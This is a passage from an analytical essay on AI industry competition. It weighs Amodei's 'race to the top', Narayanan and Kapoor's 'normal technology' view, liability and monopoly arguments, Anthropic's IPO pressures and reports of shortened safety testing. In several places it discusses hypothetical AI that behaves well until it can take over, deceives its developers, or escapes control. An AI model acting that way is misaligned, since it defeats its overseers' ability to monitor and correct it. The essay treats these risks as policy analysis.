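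Independent evaluators working inside the companies could in principle do some of this research without founding another rival. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit evaluators, but thezvi reports that neither has given them the full employee-like access it promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

Altman (2026) gives another reason for OpenAI to release models as it develops them. He says in *Our principles* that society needs to contend with each level of capability in turn, and he calls this strategy iterative deployment. It grew out of OpenAI's nervousness about publishing the weights of GPT-2, an early model, though he now considers that nervousness misplaced. The strategy suits harms that appear in ordinary use and can be repaired. It does much less about a system that behaves well until its first chance to take over, and Altman acknowledges that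 it cannot be OpenAI's only safety strategy.

### The race to the top

The most original of the four arguments is that a careful company improves its competitors, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". A company publishes its safety techniques and others adopt them. Its responsible practices attract the best people, so competitors copy those practices too, and its public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry. Amodei stresses that he doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

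Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice X, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that after a few candidates have done so, other companies almost always "become much more interested in X".

The story is appealing, but he is an interested party and gives no example of X. thezvi also likes the dynamic, but worries slightly that applicants may cite X to fit in, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters. There is at least one public case, though. The Hindustan Times reports that Altman committed OpenAI to outside evaluators within days of Anthropic making the same commitment.

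The test above leaves out this effect, which could change the answer and does not require the company to win. In the earlier example, taking part raised the total risk from 19% to 19.5%. If the company's influence also makes the reckless developers a bit less reckless, so that r falls from 20% to 18%, the total is 18.5% and taking part was worthwhile.

Amodei grants in a footnote that the "race to the top" still works for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. thezvi concludes that Anthropic could do much of this good from second place. He argues that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both, which is not worth it if the "top" is inadequate for superintelligence.

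Google uses similar language. Senior vice president James Manyika says the only race Google wants to be in is the one to get the technology right, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). The same report describes an essay in which two DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, criticise OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a "worrying" decline in the transparency of its reasoning. Such public criticism is another way for one company to put pressure on another. But Shah and Dragan also think that competition may weaken companies' motive to improve transparency and that regulation could help, so they evidently do not expect the race to the top to be enough.

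### What waiting costs

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. If he is right, some people will die during any delay who would have lived if AI had advanced faster.

Hassabis wants to build AI for its benefits. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes his plan since founding DeepMind as solving intelligence first, then using it to solve everything else. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that he expects AI to speed up drug discovery and the development of clean energy and new materials. He also thinks that curing major diseases is the most effective way to win people over to AI. He may well be right, but winning people over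 would not show that anyone can control a superintelligence.

This argument is hard to combine with "someone else will build it". If AI is coming regardless, so are the cures, and one company's absence would delay them only a little. If its absence would delay them a lot, its presence must be speeding up the whole field a lot, and d is large. A company can avoid this problem by speeding up medicine separately from general capability, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Anthropic cited AlphaFold in 2023 as already speeding up biology. But AlphaFold is a specialised tool, and building it didn't require superintelligence.

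Neither Amodei nor Hassabis concludes that the field should go as fast as it can. Amodei wants to slow down despite the cures. Hassabis thinks competition is outpacing the field's understanding of the risks and calls proceeding with "cautious optimism" the correct strategy when so much is uncertain, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*.

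### One more competitor

Even a careful new company adds to the competition. Altman helped found OpenAI because he wanted someone other than Google to build advanced AI first. Some of the people who led the training of OpenAI's model GPT-3 then founded Anthropic, which left at least three companies competing in a field where people had worried about one racing ahead.

Anthropic says in its defence that it took care not to push AI capabilities forward. It generally does not publish research that makes models more capable, and it delayed releasing Claude in 2022. Amodei would add that a sizable number of developers can build powerful AI anyway. These points are fair for a company that is behind but weaker for one that leads, and Amodei accepts that this is a real tension.

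OpenAI's Charter contains a more radical answer, a promise to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Honouring the promise would remove a competitor when the race is most dangerous. However, OpenAI decides who qualifies. In September 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of a "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, just short of that trigger, and the two companies were still rivals. Altman's principles of April 2026 don't repeat the promise. They include a looser statement about periods when OpenAI will need to work with other AGI efforts on serious safety problems before going further.

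### Everyone can say it

A viral post on the Chinese app WeChat, purportedly by an engineer at the AI company DeepSeek, warns that Anthropic creating superintelligent AI "would be no less than Hitler acquiring atomic bomb technology before the Allies". The post argues that a better future is only possible if Anthropic loses to open-source AI, which is the same argument Anthropic makes, with the names swapped.

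A company that argues it should stay at the frontier because it is more careful than its competitors may be right. But nearly every company in the race believes it is the careful one, so outsiders can learn very little from that belief, even when it is sincere.

The combined effect of taking part can also be worse than each company's estimate suggests. Suppose five companies each think that taking part raises the chance of a careful leader by 0.3. Those increases would add up to 1.5, but a probability can't rise by more than 1, so at least some of the estimates are too high. The acceleration the companies cause has no such limit. All five could therefore sincerely believe they pass the test and still produce a race they all regret.

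The natural reply is that outsiders can check how careful a company is through published risk reports and embedded evaluators. Soares and Yudkowsky would answer that observers are grading Anthropic "on a curve". However, that objection is about the size of s. The test is only whether taking part lowers the total risk, which it can do even when the remaining risk is far too high.

### What money does to the purpose

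Karpf holds that the arc of any new technology "bends toward money". He notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a $30 trillion market, while its chief executive asked for restraint. The fear is that a company that has to earn revenue to stay at the frontier will gradually make revenue its purpose. In the test, s would then rise towards r. If s rises from 15% to 18% in the first example, the gain shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.6.

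Critics often cite changes to OpenAI's mission statement, but these are weaker evidence than they seem, because the 2018 Charter had already stated the mission without the words "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Fortune (2026) found those words attached to the promise to benefit humanity in the earliest versions in OpenAI's filings, from 2016 and 2017. According to Willison, they were still there in 2020 and 2021, but the mission as Altman gives it in 2026 lacks them.

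In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, thezvi says that Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google on condition that nobody would put its technology to certain military uses. Google has now agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for essentially whatever the government wants, including autonomous weapons, and the researcher Alex Turner resigned after failing to prevent it. Military contracts are a different matter from extinction, but in this case Google put its own interests ahead of the founder's conditions.

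The market also does not reliably punish carelessness. Volkswagen and Boeing are still very large companies, even though, as Soares and Yudkowsky note, Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people after managers had played down a flaw they knew about.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or substantial parts of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. One example is the delay to its next model in November 2026. thezvi concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, which seems fair. Amodei has also written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

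### Why they do not stop

Soares and Yudkowsky ask why people who fear a catastrophe keep building AI. They write that a company that really believes others force it to race should be begging world leaders to end the "suicide race". Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, imagines a future species reading the AI builders' essays and open letters as if they were a model's written reasoning. The species would find the builders repeatedly warning each other that this could end badly, then going back to work. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, argues from the other side of politics that companies that want to slow down can do so without anyone's permission.

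The companies' best answer is the test itself. If q × (r − s) is larger than d, a careful company makes everyone less safe by leaving. In that case, a company can consistently fear the technology and still build it, because the more it fears a reckless leader, the stronger its reason to stay.

The case for staying at the frontier doesn't explain why a company would refrain from asking for a stop that bound everybody. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that in September 2026 Anthropic committed to doing only one thing alone, which was to let others watch it, while any real slowdown depended on other people. thezvi, repeating a request from Alexander, wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Amodei has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian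 states must not build AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that safe AI is possible. Only the first reason concerns rivals. He would still have the other two without it, so "someone else will build it" cannot be his whole case.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. In 2023, the company described a pessimistic scenario in which safety is essentially unsolvable and its job would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm. But it warned in the same document that such a world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot. thezvi finds no explanation of why Anthropic would notice in time. Amodei's promise depends on the evidence arriving before the system it concerns, and by Anthropic's own description of the pessimistic case,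 the chance of that may be small.

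## The case that the danger is overstated and competition does more good than harm

People who think the danger is overstated have different reasons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will spread slowly enough for people to keep control of it, and they are the only ones in this group who have argued in detail that people will keep control. Defenders of the market think customers and courts will punish unsafe products, and they fear a monopoly more than a race. Others suspect that the companies' warnings are sales talk or an attempt to get regulation that protects them from competitors.

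### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

The argument starts with the delay between a new capability and its effects. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people then have to change how they work before the products do much. Productivity gains from electricity took nearly 40 years from Edison's first central power station to show up in the statistics, because factory owners first had to rearrange their factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted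 for 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Vinsel (2026) made a similar point in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, telling a meeting of historians in November 2026 that people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. The health-records company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool was partly relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

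Narayanan and Kapoor think this slowness also protects people from AI with bad aims. In their example, if a robot told to get paperclips from the store as fast as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run something important. MIRI worries that a system could behave well until it has power, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem. They say that developers can look inside a system and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

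MIRI assumes that a sufficiently capable system will gain power, so safety depends entirely on its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably grow indefinitely, but they want to keep AI from gaining power. Operators can give a system access only to what it needs for its task, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit.

Withholding power from AI is a real alternative to alignment because nobody has to check a machine's aims. But people would have to keep withholding that power as the systems become steadily more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the temptation to let AI do ever larger tasks from end to end. They expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be commercially worthwhile. That seems right for error-prone AI, but less so for AI that does excellent work until it has a reason not to.

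### Self-driving cars and the race to the bottom

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that rivalry can wreck safety. Garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early aviation all had races to the bottom because, as in the third step of the critics' argument, the companies could make other people bear the consequences of poor safety. The races ended once regulators made the companies bear those consequences themselves. They therefore expect AI races to be specific to particular industries, and want each industry's regulators to deal with its own.

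Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture, deployed cautiously, and has the best safety record. Cruise deployed more aggressively, had worse results, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. Tesla has also been aggressive and faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, though it is not yet clear how much these will harm the company. Narayanan and Kapoor think carelessness helped cause the failures. The link is fairly direct for Cruise, since losing its licence was a large part of why it fell behind.

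Four companies are a small sample, and one of them could still succeed or fail. The example also supports free markets less than it first appears to, because a regulator took away Cruise's licence. Still, it refutes the idea that the most reckless competitor always wins.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently. TikTok pressured its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, market forces arguably failed to protect users, and regulators were slow. One reason is that when a faulty vehicle causes a crash, investigators can usually trace the cause, while researchers still argue about what a social media feed does to people.

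The race that worries the critics differs from both. Waymo and Cruise competed to put a product on the road, where everyone could see the accidents. Frontier companies also compete to develop more capable models, and the critics fear what happens inside the company before there is a product. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are less concerned about this kind of race because they think the risks come mainly from deployment. They leave military AI out of their analysis. If they're wrong about where the risks come from, the record of self-driving cars is weak evidence that this race is safe.

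### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience to nonproliferation. Nonproliferation means limiting who can get powerful AI, for instance by requiring licences or banning the publication of model weights, while resilience means strengthening society's ability to withstand harm from any source.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up their passwords. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or for fraud, so training it to refuse either blocks honest users or fails to stop criminals. Email scanners, browser warnings and staff training work no matter who or what wrote the message. Restricting AI to a few approved models can also make failures larger, because one flaw in a model that most applications depend on affects all of them, much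 as worms once spread through the world's many Windows computers.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing sceptics of environmental doom, reaches a similar position without relying on the theory of slow adoption. The writers see little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, but they grant that software can do terrible damage without it. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones, and remedies are more readily available than either people who predict catastrophe or their critics suppose.

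Most resilience measures, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, are useful whatever one's view of AI, but a few are not. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that promoting competition through openly published models could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend pursuing such measures "cautiously" while being ready to change course. However, published weights can't be recalled, whereas a government that restricts models too tightly can relax the rules later, although any good the models would have done in the meantime is lost.

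### What they have written since 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that their argument from slow adoption was about jobs. They did so in May 2026 in AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of the economy but not their optimism about safety. They explain that misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They don't extend this point to misaligned AI, but it seems to apply there too, since a system that turned against its developer wouldn't have to wait for hospitals and insurers to adopt it.

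They still oppose restricting models. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the core techniques of AI are widely known, and they estimate that rivals can match the most capable models within months. They argue that if restrictions gain only a few months, the urgent job is to strengthen defences before everyone has the same abilities. They have little objection to measures such as voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. This reasoning makes good sense for misuse, but fast imitation is a problem for loss of control, since a careful company that stopped at a dangerous threshold would have only months before others reached it.

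Narayanan (2026) makes the more important qualification in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. He defends the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't "particularly losing sleep over it". According to the original essay, a gradual increase in automated AI research was already more likely than one decisive moment.

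Critics such as Soares expect this condition to be met. Narayanan also says that AI is advancing very rapidly at software engineering and AI research, and that his own field is the first to face the question of how to adapt. So the constraints he relies on may be weakest where recursive self-improvement would start, because an AI company that uses its own model for its own research does not have to win over cautious customers or get a product licence.

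Narayanan and Kapoor do have evidence that this isn't happening yet. In *At a glance*, they list an August 2026 essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which draws on two case studies. Two cases are not many, and findings in this field can go out of date quickly. Their disagreement with the companies is narrower than the word "normal" suggests. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan includes existential threats among the "valid things to worry about", and expects many bottlenecks between growing capability and any such outcome.

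### Leaving safety to the market

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has said that a company should not release a product if it is unsafe. Companies have commercial reasons to follow this advice, because customers abandon products that hurt them, victims sue, and a ruined reputation is expensive to repair.

The law already gives victims some of the tools they need. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, argues that existing law applies to AI companies. Product liability law covers dangerous goods, companies have a general duty not to be negligent, and consumer protection law can apply when a business fails to take adequate precautions. Several judges have let suits against AI companies go forward at the initial stage. Khan still wants mandatory testing and the break-up of the largest AI companies. But if she is right about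 existing law, careless developers face more legal risk than people usually imply when they call the industry unregulated.

How much care this buys depends on the size of the harm. Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of an accident by Δp. Let H be the damage, W what the company is worth, and k the chance that victims win in court. As with the extra month of testing, the company can lose no more than W, so the precaution saves it, in expected damages,

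Δp × k × min(H, W)

The table takes Δp as one percentage point and W as $300 billion.

| Accident (invented figures) | Damage | k | Worth of the precaution to the world | Worth to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data breach | $2 billion | 0.8 | $20 million | $16 million |
| Major disaster | $10 trillion | 0.8 | $100 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Extinction | No meaningful limit | 0 | No meaningful limit | $0 |

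The threat of a lawsuit gives the company most of the incentive it should have to prevent the breach, about a fortieth of what it should have to prevent the disaster, and none to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. The threat of losing customers or reputation falls short in the same way.

Liability might reduce extinction risk indirectly. If the carelessness that could kill everyone also causes smaller accidents, courts can punish those, and companies will become more careful in general. Khan wants prosecutors to hold AI executives accountable now for the attack on Hugging Face and similar breaches. This could do real good, but it depends on small failures coming first, and MIRI expects the most dangerous systems to cause none until they can defeat humanity.

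Huang's rule also assumes that the company knows whether the product is safe. And a company could follow the rule fully and still lose control of a model it had never sold.

### Rivalry as a protection

Defenders of the market also value competition because it keeps power from being concentrated in a few hands. In *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe*, a September 2026 essay in the libertarian magazine Reason, Matthew Petti argues that many AI researchers and their fiercest critics share an almost religious belief in a coming superintelligence. He says this leads both groups to favour keeping AI under the control of an "unaccountable monopoly". He also argues that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public knowing less about AI and without the technology to defend itself against harmful uses.

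Petti's best example is *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by prominent people in AI safety. In the happy one, the US government merges all the AI laboratories under presidential control, puts the world's advanced computers under international control, and eventually creates a world government run by a benevolent AI. Even a reader who accepts the risk of extinction can find this alarming. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about concentration of power. They grant that a very large company with a poor attitude to accidents "might take down civilization with it", and give this as a reason to decentralise.

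Whether more developers make the world safer depends on how many of them have to fail to cause a disaster. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of a serious failure, independent of the others. If a country's hospitals all rely on one developer, they have a 1% chance of all losing service at once. If they are spread across ten, a simultaneous failure is too unlikely to need planning for. But if a single escaped system is enough to cause a catastrophe, going from one developer to ten raises the chance of one from 1% to about 9.6%.

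So competition protects people from the failures Narayanan and Kapoor mostly write about but exposes them further to the one MIRI writes about. Petti could reply that the nine other developers would help contain the one escaped system. They might, if their own systems were about as capable as the escaped one and still did what their developers wanted. But recursive self-improvement could let one developer pull far ahead, and misalignment could stop the other systems from doing what their developers want.

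A fear of monopoly is also not evidence that extinction is unlikely. Petti does raise good questions about the critics' assumptions, such as whether AI will always have "jagged intelligence", brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. But someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10% can accept the whole argument about tyranny and still conclude that some concentration of power is the lesser evil.

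### Suspicion about motives

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, say that calls for caution protect established companies or advertise their products. Their suspicion is understandable, since it is odd for a company to warn people about its own products.

The charge of protectionism is more serious. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* accuses safety campaigners and Anthropic of wanting to become permanent gatekeepers, to the disadvantage of smaller companies and independent developers. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) renewed the accusation on December 1, after Anthropic's share listing and Amodei's second essay on pacing. It claims that the outside auditors he wants would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to his company.

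Others see warnings about AI's dangers as advertising. According to Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026), Altman warned energy utilities about an AI attack on the power grid while pitching OpenAI's products to them. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* argues that talk of what AI might one day decide to do distracts from what its makers are choosing to do now.

Some suspect the opposite, that the companies want to avoid regulation. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, welcomes a slowdown but thinks Amodei's September proposals could be an effort to pre-empt government rules. Khan describes them as letting the companies police themselves. That description fits Amodei's later proposals badly. According to Hot Air's summary, they include mandatory testing by government agencies or government-licensed organisations, and a government power to block a model's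 training as well as its release.

### Alexander's reply

In October 2026 Alexander answered three versions of the charge: that the companies are hyping their products, that they are distracting people from present harms, and that they are seeking rules that would ban everyone else. He considers all three clearly false, for three reasons.

His first reason is that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried. Most of the researchers in the 2024 survey he cites were academics, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise it. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing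 Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

Alexander also argues that the companies' leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. His main example is Amodei, who debated the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avert such a race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, repeatedly raised the question of how to raise money and win.

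Finally, Alexander says that the plots would be "incredibly dumb" if they were real. This argument is most convincing when applied to advertising, because a company could show off its model by publishing impressive results without telling customers that its products might kill them. It is less convincing when applied to Altman's warning to the utilities, because customers could pay to reduce the danger he described.

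Alexander's evidence is strong enough to refute the idea that the fear is invented, but it does less to answer the charge of protectionism, which doesn't require anyone to be lying. The Dossier says that most of the people it attacks are "genuinely sincere" and believe that only they can be trusted with AI. Someone who believed this would support rules that favour his own company with a clear conscience. Since people with good motives can support bad rules, it is more useful to examine the rules.

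The lobbying record suggests that large AI companies generally expected strict rules to hurt them, which doesn't look like an industry-wide plot to bring such rules about. In 2024 Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* described technology companies spending heavily to block or weaken AI laws. Meta had thirty lobbyists on AI, and OpenAI had lobbied to water down the EU's AI Act while calling for regulation in public. This evidence is two years old and is of little use for judging Anthropic.

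Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* reports Alexander's estimate, from another essay, that safety rules add at most 1–2% to the cost of training. An increase that small wouldn't keep out a serious rival, but much of the cost of an audit is the same for every developer, so it falls hardest on those with small budgets. Compliance costs of $10 million would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but double the cost of a $10 million one. Rules that apply only above some level of spending or capability avoid most of this problem.

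A limit on the pace of AI development would restrain the leading company first while those behind could still catch up, so a leader who only wanted to stay ahead would have little reason to ask for one. But if the limit held every company to the same rate of progress regardless of its position, it would preserve the ranking, and cynics could reasonably suspect the leader of protecting its position.

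People who fear extinction also have reason to worry about regulatory capture, because an auditor who owes his career to the companies may pass a dangerous model as well as keep small rivals out. Richard Ngo, commenting on the LessWrong post *ai regulation is unsafe*, doubted that supporters of regulation had thought much about how capture could undermine their goal.

None of this bears directly on whether the danger is real. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* compares the AI companies with oil companies that began repeating scientists' climate warnings once governments seemed ready to act, while still lobbying against rules they disliked. The comparison may well be fair to the AI companies, but the climate warnings were true even when oil companies repeated them.

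### What the quiet years show

No catastrophe of the kind the critics predict has occurred. How much this counts against them depends on what they predicted. Hubinger's figure of 10% within a decade is about 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. Someone who gives that forecast and no risk at all a 50% chance each of being right should lower their confidence in the forecast only to 49.2% after three years without a catastrophe. Soares's figure of 50% within a decade is easier to test, since five such years would lower confidence in it from 50% to about 41%.

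Even these drops are too large if the risk comes mostly from systems that nobody has built yet, as Hubinger and Coxon say. In *AI #194*, the blogger thezvi expects some people to declare the warnings discredited if 2027 passes without disaster. He thinks those who gave the warnings should then lose some credibility, about as much as the forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016, would have lost had Hillary Clinton won. That seems fair. But quiet years would be weak evidence for or against such a forecast, so the critics' case has to rest on their arguments about AI aims and power.

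The precedents on the other side have a similar defect. Steamboats, mines and early aircraft became safer because people wrote rules after fatal accidents. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record it, so these precedents can't show that every technology gives people a chance to learn from its accidents.

Narayanan and Kapoor say what evidence would count against their view. They propose tracking how fast people adopt AI for consequential tasks, and they had seen no rapid adoption of that kind when they wrote in 2025. By Narayanan's own condition, AI research is the area to watch most closely, because a sudden acceleration there would mean that the past was no longer a good guide.

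## Whether competition has made companies release too soon

Nearly everyone in the dispute, including the people who run the companies, agrees that rivalry creates pressure to hurry. They disagree about how often companies give in to it. The record is mixed, partly because "too soon" can mean earlier than a company would have released a model without rivals, or earlier than is safe, and a release can be one without being the other. Outsiders can rarely judge whether a release was safe, but they can sometimes tell whether a company shortened checks that its own testers wanted or dropped a promise it had made.

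### Where the pressure comes from

Anthropic had to describe competitive pressure in unusual detail when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus, which describes the company's business and risks to investors, says its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old.

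That figure shows that customers want the newest Claude, but not how many would leave if its release were delayed. A company that releases a new model every couple of months, and whose customers switch to each one, will earn most of its money from new models even if it has no rivals.

A company that delayed a release would probably lose some business. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes this largely to the quality of the models, since people disliked several versions of Claude that year and OpenAI's Astra was impressive, though he mentions claims that the season also played a part. Prices are falling too. Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI had made a fivefold cut in July. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones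 by only about four months, so a company that releases a few months late may have to compete with a much cheaper model.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single index of AI capability. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead on that index changed hands about every seven weeks. If a company holds back the best model for two months, a competitor may have released a better one by then.

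Companies must also pay for computing whether or not they have anything new to sell. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. (An earlier version of the filing gave a firm minimum of $417 billion, which could nearly double with contracts that Anthropic can cancel or has only planned.) Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. If Anthropic paid them evenly over ten years, it would owe roughly $90 billion a year.

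Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that one set of Anthropic's contracts, with SpaceX's AI business, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is more than half of what Anthropic earned per month in the third quarter. Its customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its own costs are fixed. Anthropic warns that slow growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

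Anthropic had over $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so one bad quarter would not ruin it. A special share also gives its founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so the new shareholders cannot force them to hurry. The founders chose to make commitments that only fast growth can pay for, although the contracts now bind them.

Companies also have a reason to hurry that is separate from customer demand, because better models speed up their research. A company can use a better model to write code and run experiments for the next one, so each week without that model slows its work. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this the core of the business plan. Anthropic calls it "closing the loop" and claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic concedes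 in the same filing that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that the company is asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

All these figures come from Anthropic because it is the only one of the three leading companies that has had to publish a prospectus for an AI-only business. OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list its shares.

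### Testing in days instead of months

The best-known case of hurried testing is GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced on May 13, 2024, one day before Google presented new versions of Gemini at its annual developer conference. Two months later the Washington Post, citing people familiar with the launch, reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date it had already set. One of them complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

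This is decent evidence of a rush, but the evidence that Google caused it is weaker. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They allege that Altman brought the launch forward to beat Gemini and so cut months of planned safety testing to a week. Lawyers for other families repeated the allegation in seven more lawsuits that November. OpenAI denies that it is responsible for the death. The dates fit the families' account, but a company that had finished its tests might also choose to launch a day before a rival to get more attention. A complaint contains only what one side hopes to prove, though a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages that would settle the question.

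In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that some testers now had only days to examine a new model. They had been given six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter testing periods. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

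OpenAI's own documents support both sides. When it updated its safety framework a few days later, it described a growing set of automated tests meant to keep up with faster releases, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας*, a Greek account of a TechCrunch story. The company was still testing, but it was fitting the tests to its release schedule. Whether this lost anything depends on the kind of test. Automated tests can put ten thousand known questions to a model overnight, and they do this better than people would. They are much less useful for discovering an ability that nobody has thought to ask about, which is the sort of work the tester who needed two months was doing.

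Both accounts concern models that almost nobody thinks could have caused extinction. They matter to the larger argument only as evidence of what OpenAI does when a test conflicts with a launch date, and they are old by the standards of this field.

A rival's success does not always take time away from safety work. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten GPT-5 on important tests, Altman declared a "code red" and moved staff to improving ChatGPT. According to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*, OpenAI reportedly shelved work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant, but no one has reported a delay to safety work. In the same week, Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that spends longer on each problem, after holding it back for safety evaluations. Google had the momentum at the time, and a company that is ahead can more easily delay a release.

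### Safety reports that came late

Companies usually publish a report, often called a model card or system card, on a new model's dangers and safeguards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, saying the release was experimental. A short report followed about three weeks later, and outside experts complained that it left out important details. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI also released Grok 4 without a report, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the release. xAI published a model card in August.

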